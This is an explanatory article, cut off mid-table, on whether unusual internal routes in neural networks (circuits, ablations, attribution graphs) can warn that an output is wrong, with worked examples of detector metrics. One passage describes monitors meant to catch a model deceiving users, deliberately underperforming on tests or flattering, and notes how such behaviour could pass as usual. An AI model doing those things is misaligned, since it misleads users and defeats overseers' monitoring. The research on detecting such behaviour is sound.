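# Unusual internal processing as a label-free warning that an AI model's output should not be trusted

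## What an unusual internal route is, and what it could tell us

The internal route of a neural network is the set of components and connections that produce its output on a given input. A network can reach the same answer by different routes, and since at least 2018 researchers have asked whether an unusual route is a warning sign that the answer should not be trusted. If so, a deployed system could use it to hold back or double-check an answer before giving it. Developers can measure accuracy on test questions with known answers, but the inputs a model receives in use don't come with correct answers. The common fallback is output confidence, the probability the model assigns to its answer, but networks are sometimes very confident and wrong, particularly on inputs unlike their training data.

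### Layers, heads and circuits

A network consists of layers. Each layer multiplies its input numbers by weights fixed during training, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result on. The outputs of the internal layers are called activations. The weights stay the same for every input but the activations change, so different parts of the network can matter for different inputs.

Most language models use a design called the transformer. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how every layer reads from this stream and adds its result to it, so the stream at any point is the sum of the original input and the outputs of all earlier layers. Attention layers consist of heads that work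 in parallel and move information from one token's stream to another's, while MLP layers transform each token's numbers separately. Because all layers share the stream, a late layer can use what a much earlier one added, unless a layer in between has deleted it. Even a small transformer therefore contains a very large number of possible paths from input to output.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a simple case. When the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the sum while another computes its last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes the schoolbook method of carrying the one, so its own account is poor evidence of the route it took.

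A model's accuracy is also poor evidence of how it computes its answers. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied thirty small networks trained to track whether a string of binary digits has so far contained an odd or even number of ones. All thirty reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then replaced the activations of a few internal units with those from another input and checked whether the output switched to match. The smallest set of units that worked more than 90% of the time contained two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. The study compares different networks, so it doesn't show how much a single network changes its route from one input to the next.

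Researchers usually describe routes in terms of circuits. They treat the network as a graph whose nodes are heads and layers and whose edges are the connections between them. A circuit is a subgraph they identify as responsible for some behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard procedure. Researchers pick a task the model can do, intervene on nodes and edges to see which ones affect the answer, keep those, and then form and test hypotheses about what each one does. Finally, they check whether the circuit on its own behaves like the whole network, and whether it includes anything unnecessary or omits anything that matters.

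The basic intervention is ablation, which means replacing a component's contribution with a neutral value and seeing what changes. The right neutral value is not obvious, and *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) compares three options. Mean ablation uses the component's average over a set of examples. Resample ablation uses its value on a different input. Optimal ablation uses a constant tuned to change the output as little as possible. For example, the sentence "After Anna and Tom came in, Tom gave the keys to" should end in "Anna". Resampling from the same sentence with three different names keeps the grammar and removes only the fact that one name occurs twice.

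The choice of ablation method affects the results a good deal. Zhang's team tested a well-known circuit of 26 attention heads for this kind of sentence in GPT-2 small, an early language model. When the team ablated everything outside the circuit, the circuit kept about 96% of the full model's average preference for the right name under mean ablation and about 64% under resample ablation.

Ablation can also make a component look less important than it is, because other components seem to compensate for the loss. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensation was there all along. They looked at four language models judging statements true or false, and found that one or two neurons in each carried a little over half of the signal behind the verdict. Instead of deleting this core signal outright they turned it down by degrees, and measured how much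 each later unit then contributed to the verdict. For 68 of 81 units the contribution E followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

λ is the strength of the core signal. It is 1 in the undisturbed model, 0 when the signal is removed, and −1 when it is reversed. "Own" is the part of the unit's contribution that does not depend on the core. Where γ is negative, as it was for 52 of the 68 units, the unit supports the verdict more as the core weakens. Deleting the core therefore removes the core's support for the verdict but increases the support from these units, so the experimenter sees only the net loss.

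So any map of a route that comes from ablations is an estimate. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that circuits approximate a model's average behaviour on a task well but its behaviour on any one example badly, which is a problem for anyone who wants a warning about a particular answer.

### What a warning signal consists of

Turning routes into a warning takes four ingredients:

- a description of the route
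- a reference set, meaning the inputs whose processing defines what counts as usual
- a distance between a new input's route and those in the reference set
- a threshold beyond which the system raises an alarm

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, built an early version in which all four are easy to see. For one network, which read handwritten digits, the description recorded whether each of the 40 neurons in a late layer was on (above zero) or off. The reference set was the training images that the network had classified correctly, sorted by digit. The distance was the number of neurons whose on/off state differed from the nearest stored pattern for the digit the network had chosen. The threshold, which they called γ (unrelated to the slope above), was the maximum number of differences the monitor allowed.

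This description of a route is crude because it records only which neurons in one layer were active, not how they became active or whether the answer depended on them. Any activation-based detector, meaning one that measures how far an input's activations lie from those of the reference set, has the same limitation to a lesser degree. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, object to relying on activations at all, since two models can produce nearly identical ones through quite different pathways. But activations are available whenever a model runs, with no extra computation, while extracting a circuit takes many extra runs or at least a further calculation. Most methods that researchers have tried fall somewhere between these two approaches.

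A route is unusual only relative to a reference set, so the set deserves as much thought as the description. If it includes many of the model's mistakes, similar mistakes will look normal. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) found in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that removing misclassified examples from the data used to build monitors improved the monitors. When researchers also worry about misconduct, they apply a stricter requirement and want a trusted set, made up of inputs on which they believe the model behaves well and for the right reasons.

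People often call these signals label-free, meaning that the system can compute the score without knowing the correct answer for the inputs it is judging. Cheng and colleagues' monitor is label-free in this sense, but the team needed labels to decide which training images belonged in the reference set and to choose γ, which they raised step by step on labelled images until alarms tended to coincide with errors. A threshold chosen this way depends on the labelled images resembling the inputs the system receives later. Under distribution shift, when the data in use differ from the training data, the system can still compute the score without labels, but the threshold may be wrong.

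### Single inputs, batches and whole models

Some scores apply to one input at a time. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, predict whether a language model will answer a particular question correctly. Others apply to a batch of inputs. The Circuit Shift Score of Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Inside-Out*, estimates how well an image model performs on a changed dataset as a whole. Banerjee and colleagues rank trained models by how well they are expected to handle new kinds of data.

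A method can estimate accuracy well over a batch and still misjudge single inputs, because its mistakes can cancel in the average. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) gives an example, though it does not study internal routes. It describes a model trained to decide, before answering a maths question, whether to attempt it or pass it to a stronger system. One version chose to attempt 82.4% of the questions and could solve 81.8%, so its attempt rate was a nearly perfect estimate of its accuracy on the batch. Yet only 79.0% of its individual decisions were right, fewer than if it had attempted every question.

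A team can use a batch score to detect that a model has started to perform poorly and needs attention, but not to decide which answer to withhold.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

The case for watching internal routes rests on three claims: unusual routes tend to lead to errors, errors tend to come from unusual routes, and unusual routes reveal misbehaviour. People often cite evidence for one claim as support for the others.

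The digit-reading network shows how much the two claims about errors can differ. It got 1.19% of its test images wrong, or 119 in every 10,000. The table converts the published percentages to the same scale, and its last column is calculated from them.

| Differences tolerated (γ) | Images flagged per 10,000 | Flagged images that were wrong | Share of all errors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 (10.7%) | 69% |
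| 1 | 201 | 44 (21.9%) | 37% |
| 2 | 60 | 19 (31.7%) | 16% |

With γ at 2, a flagged image was about 27 times as likely to be wrong as an image picked at random, which strongly supports the claim that unusual processing tends to produce errors. But at the same setting, about five in six errors went unflagged because their patterns looked normal. Someone who read only the figures for flagged images would trust unflagged ones far too much.

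Guérin and colleagues show that a network can be right about an unusual image and wrong about an ordinary one. Their network sorts small photographs into ten classes. When they increased the brightness by a factor of four, its accuracy fell from 93.7% to 37.9%, but it still correctly labelled one obviously over-bright photograph of a cat. A monitor that rejects strange images would discard that correct answer. The network also labelled an unaltered photograph of a frog as a ship. The monitor would miss this error because the photograph was just like those the network had trained on.

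An unusual route is different from an unusual input. A network may process a strange photograph in the normal way and an ordinary sentence in an unusual way. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that many tools meant to detect inputs from a new source instead detect atypical internal representations or unconfident predictions. This is a fair criticism if the goal is to detect new sources, but atypical internal representations are close to what someone interested in routes wants to measure.

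A usual route can also give a wrong answer. Anthropic found that Claude declines by default to answer questions about people, and that an internal "known entity" feature switches this default off when the name is familiar. This lets Claude answer correctly about the basketball player Michael Jordan. Sometimes the name is familiar but the model has no other information about the person. The feature may still switch the default off, and the model then makes up an answer. As far as the researchers traced it, the same mechanism produces the model's correct answers, so a detector of unusual routes might well miss the error.

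This suggests testing a monitor on the failures it is supposed to catch. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) makes this point about research on unfamiliar inputs, much of which is presented as a way to catch a classifier's failures but tests only whether the method can tell one dataset from another.

Detecting misbehaviour is different from detecting honest mistakes. Sharkey and colleagues list deceiving users, deliberately underperforming on tests and tailoring answers to a user's beliefs among the behaviours that developers would like to detect from a model's internals. Mechanistic anomaly detection is a proposal to flag outputs that a model produces for unusual internal reasons, without having to understand those reasons. It depends on the claim that unusual internal processing is a sign of misbehaviour. Evidence about honest mistakes does not settle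 that claim, because a model that misremembers a date and a model that lies about one may have little in common internally. A model that flatters everybody will also probably flatter people in the reference set, so its flattery would count as usual.

### Measuring how good a detector is

Researchers most often report the AUROC, which is the chance that a detector scores a random bad case above a random good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. Suppose two wrong answers score 9 and 4, and three right answers score 5, 2 and 1. The wrong answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one wrong and one right answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The AUROC needs no threshold, which makes it useful for comparing methods, but it doesn't reflect how common bad cases are. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that when the cases of interest are rare, measures based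 on precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall (the share of bad cases that raise an alarm) are more informative.

For scores that judge batches or whole models, the usual figure is a rank correlation. It measures whether the score puts things in the right order, from −1 (exactly reversed) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect). With n items and no ties, Spearman's version is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

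where d is the gap between an item's place in the two orderings. If a score ranks four datasets correctly except for swapping the last two, the squared gaps add up to 2 and ρ is 0.8. Across 48 image models, Banerjee and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.88 between their circuit-based score and accuracy on new kinds of image, against 0.58 for the best of three methods that compare activations. An ordering has limits as a guide to action. A score could rank every dataset perfectly and still leave a hospital unsure whether accuracy on the worst one was 90% or 40%.

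In selective prediction, a system answers only when a score passes a threshold, and its coverage is the share of inputs it answers. Such a system can always look more accurate by answering less, so its error rate means little without its coverage. If the digit reader withheld its answer at every alarm, setting γ to 2 would lower the error rate among answered images from 1.19% to about 1.0%, with 99.4% coverage. Setting γ to 0 would lower it to about 0.4%, with 92.3% coverage.

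None of these figures shows how often an alarm is right when bad outputs are rare. If 1,000 of 10,000 outputs are bad, a detector that catches 90% of bad outputs and flags 5% of good ones will flag 900 bad outputs and 450 good ones. Two thirds of its alarms are then right.

Now let 0.1% be bad. The same detector catches 9 of the 10 bad outputs and flags about 500 of the 9,990 good ones. Of about 509 alarms, 9 are right, which is under 2%. The detector has not got any worse, and its AUROC has not moved. In general, if a share p of outputs is bad, the share of its alarms that are right is

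0.9p / (0.9p + 0.05(1 − p))

and for small p the false alarms swamp everything else. To make even half of the alarms right at a rate of 0.1%, while still catching 90% of bad outputs, the detector would have to flag fewer than one good output in a thousand.

Ordinary mistakes are often common enough that false alarms are not a serious problem. Deliberate misbehaviour in a deployed model is presumably far rarer, so a larger share of a detector's alarms would be false. The detector could still be useful for choosing which outputs to review. A reviewer who reads 509 flagged outputs instead of all 10,000 will find 9 of the 10 bad ones with about a twentieth of the work. But if each alarm blocks the output automatically, the same detector blocks about 500 good answers to stop 9 bad ones.

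## Do wrong answers come from different circuitry? A name-completion task and checks on reasoning steps

The arithmetic on false alarms rests on the assumption that a detector can score bad outputs higher than good ones. For ordinary mistakes, a detector of unusual routes can do that only if the model tends to reach wrong answers by a different route from the one it uses for right answers. One of the closest studies of this question uses a deliberately small task.

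### Two names, one right answer

GPT-2 small's task is to finish sentences like the one about Anna and Tom with the name that isn't repeated. Zhang and colleagues generated 100,000 such test prompts and compared the model's scores for the two names. The wrong name scored higher on 884 prompts, just under 0.9%.

Errors this rare barely affect an average, which is how researchers usually judge a circuit. So the team split the prompts by whether the full model had got them right, ran each circuit with everything outside it ablated, and calculated two figures:

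- A_ok, the share of the model's right answers that the circuit also gives
- A_err, the share of the model's wrong answers that the circuit also gives

A circuit that fully accounted for the model's choices would score 100% on both.

The researchers tested four circuits. Earlier researchers had assembled the one with 26 attention heads by hand, and the other three came from automatic methods. ACDC tries removing connections one at a time and leaves out those that hardly affect the output. EAP-IG uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters. Edge Pruning learns which connections can be switched off. All three are designed to match the model's full output, whether or not it is correct, so they don't inherently favor right answers.

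Under mean ablation, the four circuits matched 97.3% to 99.5% of the model's right answers but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. Since there are only two names to choose from, a circuit that doesn't reproduce an error must give the correct answer. The hand-built circuit does this on about 85% of the prompts that the full model gets wrong. Its match rates on right and wrong answers imply that it would get about 0.6% of prompts wrong on its own, fewer than the full model, and that most of these mistakes would be on prompts the full model gets right.

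The size of the gap depends on the ablation method. With resample ablation, the hand-built circuit reproduced 40.6% of the errors, but it matched only about 91% of the right answers.

The rarity of errors explains some of the gap in agreement between right answers and errors, but not all of it. The 13,000 prompts used by the automatic methods included only 135 errors. When the team gave errors half of the total weight in ACDC, agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, while agreement on right answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. There was also a gap on a task where errors are common. Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, got 38.4% of a set of multiple-choice science questions wrong. A circuit extracted from that set with 1% of the model's connections matched 80.3% of right answers and 54.4% of errors on new questions.

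### Putting the missing heads back

If the standard circuit leaves out the components that cause the errors, adding them should bring the errors back. Zhang's team searched 3,574 possible additions, each a single attention head acting at one position in the sentence. They wanted a small set that reproduced more errors while lowering agreement on right answers by at most half a percentage point.

They settled on 63 of these head-position nodes and tested them on 26,000 new prompts, which included 225 errors. Agreement on errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, or from 32 errors to 169. Agreement on right answers fell from 99.34% to 98.93%. Because right answers are so much more common, this small fall meant 106 fewer matches on right answers, compared with 137 more on errors. On another fresh sample, agreement on right answers fell by 0.85 points, more than they had meant to allow. When they switched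 to resampling ablation, the additions raised agreement on both errors and right answers.

Adding any 63 nodes would probably help, so the team built random extensions with a matching structure. These reproduced between 17.3% and 41.3% of errors, with a median of 29.3%. None came close to 75.1%, but a typical one doubled the hand-built circuit's score, which is a reason to be cautious about small improvements of this kind. The team also tried adding a constant bonus to the repeated name, set so that it lost as many right answers as the extension did, and this reproduced 20.4% of errors. The selected nodes must therefore carry information about which particular prompts the model gets wrong.

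One of those prompts reads "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to". The answer should be Sara, but the model ranks Courtney higher. In the hand-built circuit, late heads called name movers copy a name to the output. Slightly earlier heads, called S-inhibition heads (S for subject), use the information that Courtney occurs twice to steer the name movers away from her name. Nodes outside the circuit bring in information from the word "bone". This changes the output of the S-inhibition heads, so the name movers attend more to Courtney and copy the wrong name.

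The team checked this account by intervening on all 137 newly recovered errors. When they gave the original circuit only the changed inhibition signal, it chose the wrong name in 120 cases. Then, without changing the prompt, they replaced what the added heads had read from the object word with what those heads would have read from "snack", which restored the right answer in 107 cases. When they repeated the swap while holding the inhibition heads' outputs at their earlier values, 68 of the 107 corrections disappeared, so much of the object's influence runs through those heads. Nobody knows yet which property of a bone matters. A separate route through five heads in the first layer changes how easily the name movers can find the correct name, and was enough to produce the wrong answer in 35 of the 137 cases.

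The wrong answers come partly from different circuitry. The same heads write both the wrong name and the right name, but the signal they receive from heads outside the standard circuit differs. Those outside heads also run on every prompt that the model gets right. The team selected the 63 nodes because restoring them reproduces errors without disturbing many right answers. That selection doesn't show that the nodes do anything unusual when the model makes a mistake.

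### From missing heads to a warning

Zhang's team did not use the omitted heads as a detector. A simple one would run the hand-built circuit alongside the model and flag any answer where the two chose different names. On the 26,000 prompts, they disagreed on 193 of the model's 225 errors and about 170 of its 25,775 right answers. As a rough estimate from these published figures, the detector would catch 86% of errors, and slightly more than half of the answers it flagged would be wrong, which is very good for errors this rare.

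The estimate is too favorable to the idea, though, because researchers built that circuit for this one task, and the mean ablation uses average activations calculated separately for each sentence template. A system given the task and the template could get the answer by picking the name that occurs only once.

Disagreement between the circuit and the model also has to predict errors better than a simpler signal, the model's margin, which is the difference between its scores for the top two candidates. Errors tend to cluster where the margin is small, and there any disturbance, including the ablation itself, can change the answer. A disagreement might then show only that the model's confidence was low, which a developer could have learned from its output without an ablation.

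To test this, the team matched each error with a right answer whose margin was within 0.1 of the error's and compared agreement again. The table shows the results under mean ablation. In the docstring task, a four-layer model fills in the next argument name in a Python function's documentation, and it gets about 35% of cases wrong.

| Task and circuit | Right answers matched | Errors matched | Right answers matched, equal margins | Errors matched, equal margins |
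|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, hand-built | 99.5% | 15.2% | 94.9% | 14.8% |
| Names, ACDC | 97.3% | 11.8% | 91.1% | 11.3% |
| Names, EAP-IG | 99.1% | 41.7% | 81.9% | 42.4% |
| Names, Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 11.4% | 93.0% | 11.1% |
| Docstring, hand-built | 77.1% | 35.8% | 72.9% | 35.8% |
| Docstring, EAP-IG | 65.6% | 69.4% | 56.7% | 69.4% |

On the name task, the gaps shrink but remain large. At equal margins, the hand-built circuit disagrees with the model on about 5% of right answers and 85% of errors, so the disagreement provides information that the margin doesn't.

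The EAP-IG circuit for docstrings has no such deficit. It reproduces errors slightly better than right answers, and an alarm based on disagreement would go off more often when the model was right. (This too depends on the ablation. With constants tuned to preserve the output, the same circuit does reproduce right answers better.)

On the science questions, margins explain much more. A circuit with 2% of the connections in Meta's Llama-3.1 8B reproduced 80.0% of right answers and 54.9% of errors on the harder question set. Among right answers with margins similar to those of the errors, it reproduced only 46.7%, which eliminated the gap. For Gemma-2 2B, gaps of 15 to 21 points remained on the easier set at several circuit sizes. For Qwen-2.5 0.5B, adding a fixed bonus for each answer letter raised the share of errors that one circuit reproduced from 38.5% to 62.8%. Some of the errors that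 circuits fail to reproduce may therefore come from a crude preference for certain letters rather than a separate mechanism that a detector could look for.

The name task shows that errors can depend on components that a good circuit leaves out, and that this dependence can provide information beyond the model's confidence. This is limited support for a general warning, because the pattern weakens or reverses on other tasks.

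### Reading errors from an attribution graph

For most inputs, researchers have not already identified a circuit. A more general approach is to make a new map of the model's computation for each input, called an attribution graph.

The first step is to replace each MLP layer with a transcoder, a wider layer trained to imitate the MLP while using only a few of its own units at a time. These units, called features, are often easier to interpret than the MLP's neurons. For *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, each with 131,072 features, at most 128 of which are active on any token.

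The nodes of the graph are the input tokens, the active features and the likeliest output tokens, with extra nodes for whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce. The weight of the edge from node i to node j is

w_ij = a_i · (v_in,jᵀ J_ij v_out,i)

a_i is how active node i is, v_out,i is the direction in which it writes to the residual stream, and v_in,j is the direction that node j reads. J_ij describes how the layers in between transform the signal. The method freezes each attention head's pattern at its value for this input, which makes all the contributions add up neatly. The price is that the graph doesn't explain why a head attended where it did. In the Sara and Courtney error, the graph would show Courtney's name reaching the output but not the change in attention that sent it there.

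Zhao's team had the model solve Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and school maths word problems from the GSM8K dataset in written steps. They built a graph at the last token of each step and pruned it to the parts that account for 80% of the influence on the output. They then summarised each graph as a list of numbers. These cover the graph's size, the model's confidence in its output, and how strongly features fire and in which layers. They also measure the graph's shape, such as how dense it is, whether it falls into separate pieces, and how short the path is from the question to the output. The team trained a classifier on labelled steps to predict from these numbers whether a step is wrong.

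*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied nearly the same method to lines of code. Gemma-2-2B-it wrote solutions to short programming problems in Python, Java and C++, and GPT-4o judged each line.

The table gives the AUROC for each classifier and for the best rival. The rivals include measures of output confidence and of how activations change from layer to layer. The last column shows how many good steps a threshold that catches 95% of bad steps would also flag.

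| Task | Steps that are wrong | Graph classifier | Best rival | Good steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.2% | 0.76 | 0.59 | 79% |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 0.92 | 0.76 | 37% |
| Word problems | 6.6% | 0.70 | 0.63 | 80% |
| Python | 18.4% | 0.80 | 0.51 | 78% |
| Java | 38.3% | 0.68 | 0.58 | 80% |
| C++ | 33.2% | 0.72 | 0.59 | 81% |

The graph outperforms the other methods in every comparison, but an AUROC of 0.92 can still mean mostly false alarms when errors are rare. At the 95% setting, about 3% of the alarms on arithmetic steps would be correct. On word problems, about 8% would be correct, slightly more than the 6.6% from picking steps at random.

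On arithmetic, the rest of the graph adds information beyond output confidence, which is also an input to the classifier. When Zhao and colleagues removed the group of numbers that includes confidence, the AUROC fell only from 0.92 to 0.90. Removing the numbers that describe the graph's shape lowered it even less. This suggests that which features fire, and how strongly, matters more than how they connect.

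The comparison with plain activations is less convincing. The team trained simple classifiers on the model's activations, averaged over each step, and these scored between 0.53 and 0.56. But on two of the three tasks, the classifiers did best on the token embeddings, before any of the model's layers have processed the text. The low scores therefore seem more likely to reflect a weak baseline than an absence of information about errors in the activations.

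In another check, the team built graphs at the last token before each step, when the model had not yet written any of it. The classifier's AUROC dropped from 0.92 to 0.86 on arithmetic and from 0.76 to 0.69 on Boolean expressions, but stayed at 0.70 on word problems. This complicates the idea that the graph records a computation going wrong, because the classifier may partly be detecting how hard the next step is. That would still be useful for a warning.

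There is some evidence that the features contribute to errors. When the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), it correctly added 5 and 9 but then multiplied the 14 by 7 too early. The classifier flagged the step, and the team traced the mistake to a last-layer feature associated with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero, the model added 14 and 7 and got the right answer, 147. This is a single example that the researchers chose, and the feature involved was an ordinary multiplication feature that fired at the wrong moment.

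The labels are also somewhat suspect, especially in *CodeCircuit*, which instructed GPT-4o to mark a line wrong if it broke the task's requirements and to mark every later line wrong too. Later lines are therefore more likely to count as errors whatever the model was doing. The graph presumably also changes as the text gets longer, so the classifier could score well partly by detecting a line's position in the program. The AUROC on Python rises from about 0.80 to nearly 0.92 as programs grow from 10 lines to 30. *CodeCircuit* attributes this to richer internal activity in longer programs, but line position could produce the same pattern. Zhao's team avoided the problem by discarding every step after the first mistake.

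### Are the errors the unusual ones?

Both classifiers learned to recognize errors from labelled examples. Their success shows that the graphs contain information about correctness, but not that someone with only a reference set of normal steps could find errors by looking for unusual graphs. For example, a classifier can learn that wrong steps tend to have fewer active features than right ones, even if many right steps also have few.

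The transfer results also suggest that errors are not simply departures from normal processing. If they were, a classifier trained on one kind of error should work at least moderately well on another. Zhao's team found that training on Boolean expressions and testing on word problems gave an AUROC of 0.44, and the reverse gave 0.46, both slightly worse than guessing. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 0.57 on word problems, below the best rival method's 0.63. A classifier trained on all three tasks did nearly as well on arithmetic and word problems as classifiers trained on each task alone, so one detector can learn several kinds of error, but it apparently needs examples of each.

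For code, the AUROC was 0.53 to 0.62 across languages, compared with 0.68 to 0.80 within one language. He et al. are generous in calling this robust generalisation on the grounds that it always beats the probability of the model's top choice. The best transfer to C++ scored 0.593, and a rival method that needed no training scored 0.591 on the same test.

Both papers also plot the graphs in two dimensions, and the results seem to conflict. In Zhao and colleagues' plot for word problems, the wrong steps form a dense group inside a wider spread of right ones. A detector of unusualness would work badly here, since the steps furthest from the centre would be right and the errors would look typical. In *CodeCircuit* the reverse is often true, with correct lines grouped densely inside a wider spread of incorrect ones. Such a detector would work much better there because a line far from the centre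 would probably be wrong, though it would still miss errors within the dense group.

It is unclear how reliable the CodeCircuit description is. The paper calls its result consistent with that of Zhao's team, although the two descriptions are opposites. It also mentions a region containing only correct lines, which is hard to reconcile with correct lines lying inside the spread of incorrect ones. The wording may be a mistake, but the plots are weak evidence either way, because they show only the two directions in which the graphs vary most, and those may have little to do with correctness. The two teams could run a better test on the graphs they already have by defining the normal range from correct steps alone and then measuring how often new errors fall outside it.

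Errors may share a recognisable pattern within a narrower kind of task. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, studied questions that a model answers by combining facts from several retrieved passages. They compared 500 right and 500 wrong answers from Llama-3 8B Instruct on each of three datasets. Wrong answers tended to have shallower graphs, with fewer connections, more isolated fragments and heavier reliance on a single hub. On the MuSiQue dataset, right answers also drew more on the middle layers (roughly 8 to 18), where the model typically combines information from different tokens. A second model, Qwen-3 8B, showed a similar contrast.

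This is better evidence of a distinct route to wrong answers than the two-dimensional plots are, because the difference runs in the same direction on all three datasets. A plausible explanation is that the model matches surface wording instead of putting the facts together. Still, these are differences between groups, and what a shallow graph means surely depends on the question. If one passage states the answer outright, a shallow route might be normal and correct.

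Failures on more varied benchmarks look much less orderly. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) traced why small models preferred a wrong token to a right one in tasks that included following instructions, coding and maths. In one case, Qwen3-0.6B used a comma after a user had forbidden commas, and the word "commas" in the instruction had too little influence on the choice. Giving too little weight to relevant words was the most common pattern. Many of the maths errors remained unexplained.

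The team then looked for groups among 23 failures that the input words alone could not explain. They sorted the failures once by how support for the wrong token built up across the layers and once by where that support came from. The two groupings agreed no more than chance would predict (a score of −0.004, where 0 is chance). The sample is small, and it included no right answers, so the comparison can't show whether failures are unusual. But it makes a single internal signature of error seem less likely.

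### The map changes with the settings

Detecting unusual routes also requires a stable way to describe a route, but extracted circuits currently vary a good deal with the analyst's choices.

For each prompt, *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) pruned the same attribution graph with nine combinations of thresholds, leaving the model and prompt unchanged. The average overlap between the resulting circuits (the edges two circuits share divided by all the edges in either) was 0.33 for Gemma-2-2B and 0.35 for Llama-3.2-1B. At that level, two circuits of 100 edges each would share about 50.

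A separate analysis compared three threshold settings, ranging from strict to loose. Only 2.5% of edges survived in all three, because the strictest setting kept few edges, but those 625 edges carried 78% of the total influence. There seems to be a stable core of edges and many weak ones whose presence depends on the threshold. This affects the classifiers above, because some of their inputs, such as the number of edges or of separate pieces, depend heavily on the weak edges.

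*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that changing only the order in which ACDC considers the heads within a layer also leads to substantially different circuits. However, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) finds that the circuits are more stable than random circuits of the same size, with an average instability across reasonable analytic choices of 0.27, compared with 0.42 for the random ones.

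Even with perfect measurement, a component's importance would differ between inputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) finds such differences in GPT-2 small using exact interventions instead of the usual approximations. A route detector needs some variation of this kind, but much of it may be unrelated to whether the answer is right.

Wording alone can change which circuit a model uses. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 sentences in which GPT-2 small had to choose between a singular and a plural verb. The sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups had almost nothing in common, even though the grammatical task was the same. If a reference set contained only one group, every sentence from the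 other would look abnormal, including those the model got right. A developer could add more phrasings, but Wu and colleagues point out that the possible templates are endless, and each addition widens the range of processing that counts as usual, which makes errors harder to detect.

Their work also shows how a score can seem to detect odd routes while measuring something else. A common measure of how badly a circuit accounts for one input is

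U = |1 − Q_circuit / Q_model|

where Q is how much the output shifts between two versions of the input, such as "The book on the table" and "The books on the table". Suppose the circuit's shift falls short of the model's by 0.1. If the model's own shift is 0.5, U is 0.2. If it is 0.05, U is 2, although the circuit is off by exactly the same amount. Wu's team found that extremely poor scores often arise in this way, from inputs on which the model barely reacts. They consider this largely harmless when judging circuits. In a warning system it would matter more, because the alarm would tend to go off wherever the model's response was weak, and much of the apparent evidence about routes could again be a matter of small margins.

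Zhao and colleagues fixed their settings in advance and extracted every graph in the same way, so a change of threshold can't explain why right and wrong steps differed. The choice of threshold could still affect which steps look unusual, so a developer would want to check whether the same steps are flagged under other reasonable thresholds. This check takes little extra computation once a graph exists. In Parekh's experiments, re-pruning the graph and combining the results added 5.5% to the running time. Building the graph takes far more computation, and Zhao's team consider their method too computationally demanding to serve as a practical verifier.

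## Predicting accuracy on changed data in image models without labels

Circuit extraction takes a lot of computation, and its results are sensitive to the analyst's settings. Both problems matter less when researchers assess a large batch of inputs, because they can average over the batch and need to do so only occasionally. Image models are convenient for trying this because their inputs change in recognizable ways, such as when a hospital buys a new scanner, and researchers can check predictions of accuracy against many collections of labelled images.

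Peng and colleagues study vision transformers, which cut an image into small patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. Their Circuit Shift Score, used after deployment, measures how much the ranking of the model's connections by importance differs between familiar images and a batch of new ones. The more the ranking changes, the lower they expect the model's accuracy on the new batch to be.

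### From edge weights to a score

The weight of an edge e is the average change in the model's output when that edge is removed:

c(e) = average over images x of KL(M without e (x), M(x))

M(x) is the list of probabilities the model gives to the possible classes for image x. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one list of probabilities is from another, and is zero when they are identical. The team removes an edge by mean ablation. The formula compares the model's output with an altered version of it, so it doesn't use the correct answer.

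Removing edges one at a time would require a separate model run for each, so the team used EAP-IG to estimate all the weights together from gradients. They also tested a more faithful method, Uniform Gradient Sampling. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, the average gap between the circuits and the full model was 0.102 with that method, 0.325 with EAP-IG and 0.732 with edges picked at random. They rejected Uniform Gradient Sampling because it takes far more computation, so the weights behind the score are fairly rough estimates.

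Next, the team ranks the edges by weight on familiar images, ranks them again on new images, and compares the two rankings. Suppose a model had only five edges, with these invented weights:

| Edge | Weight on familiar images | Rank | Weight on new images | Rank | Squared gap in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1 | 0.20 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 0.30 | 2 | 0.45 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.12 | 3 | 0.10 | 4 | 1 |
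| D | 0.05 | 4 | 0.02 | 5 | 1 |
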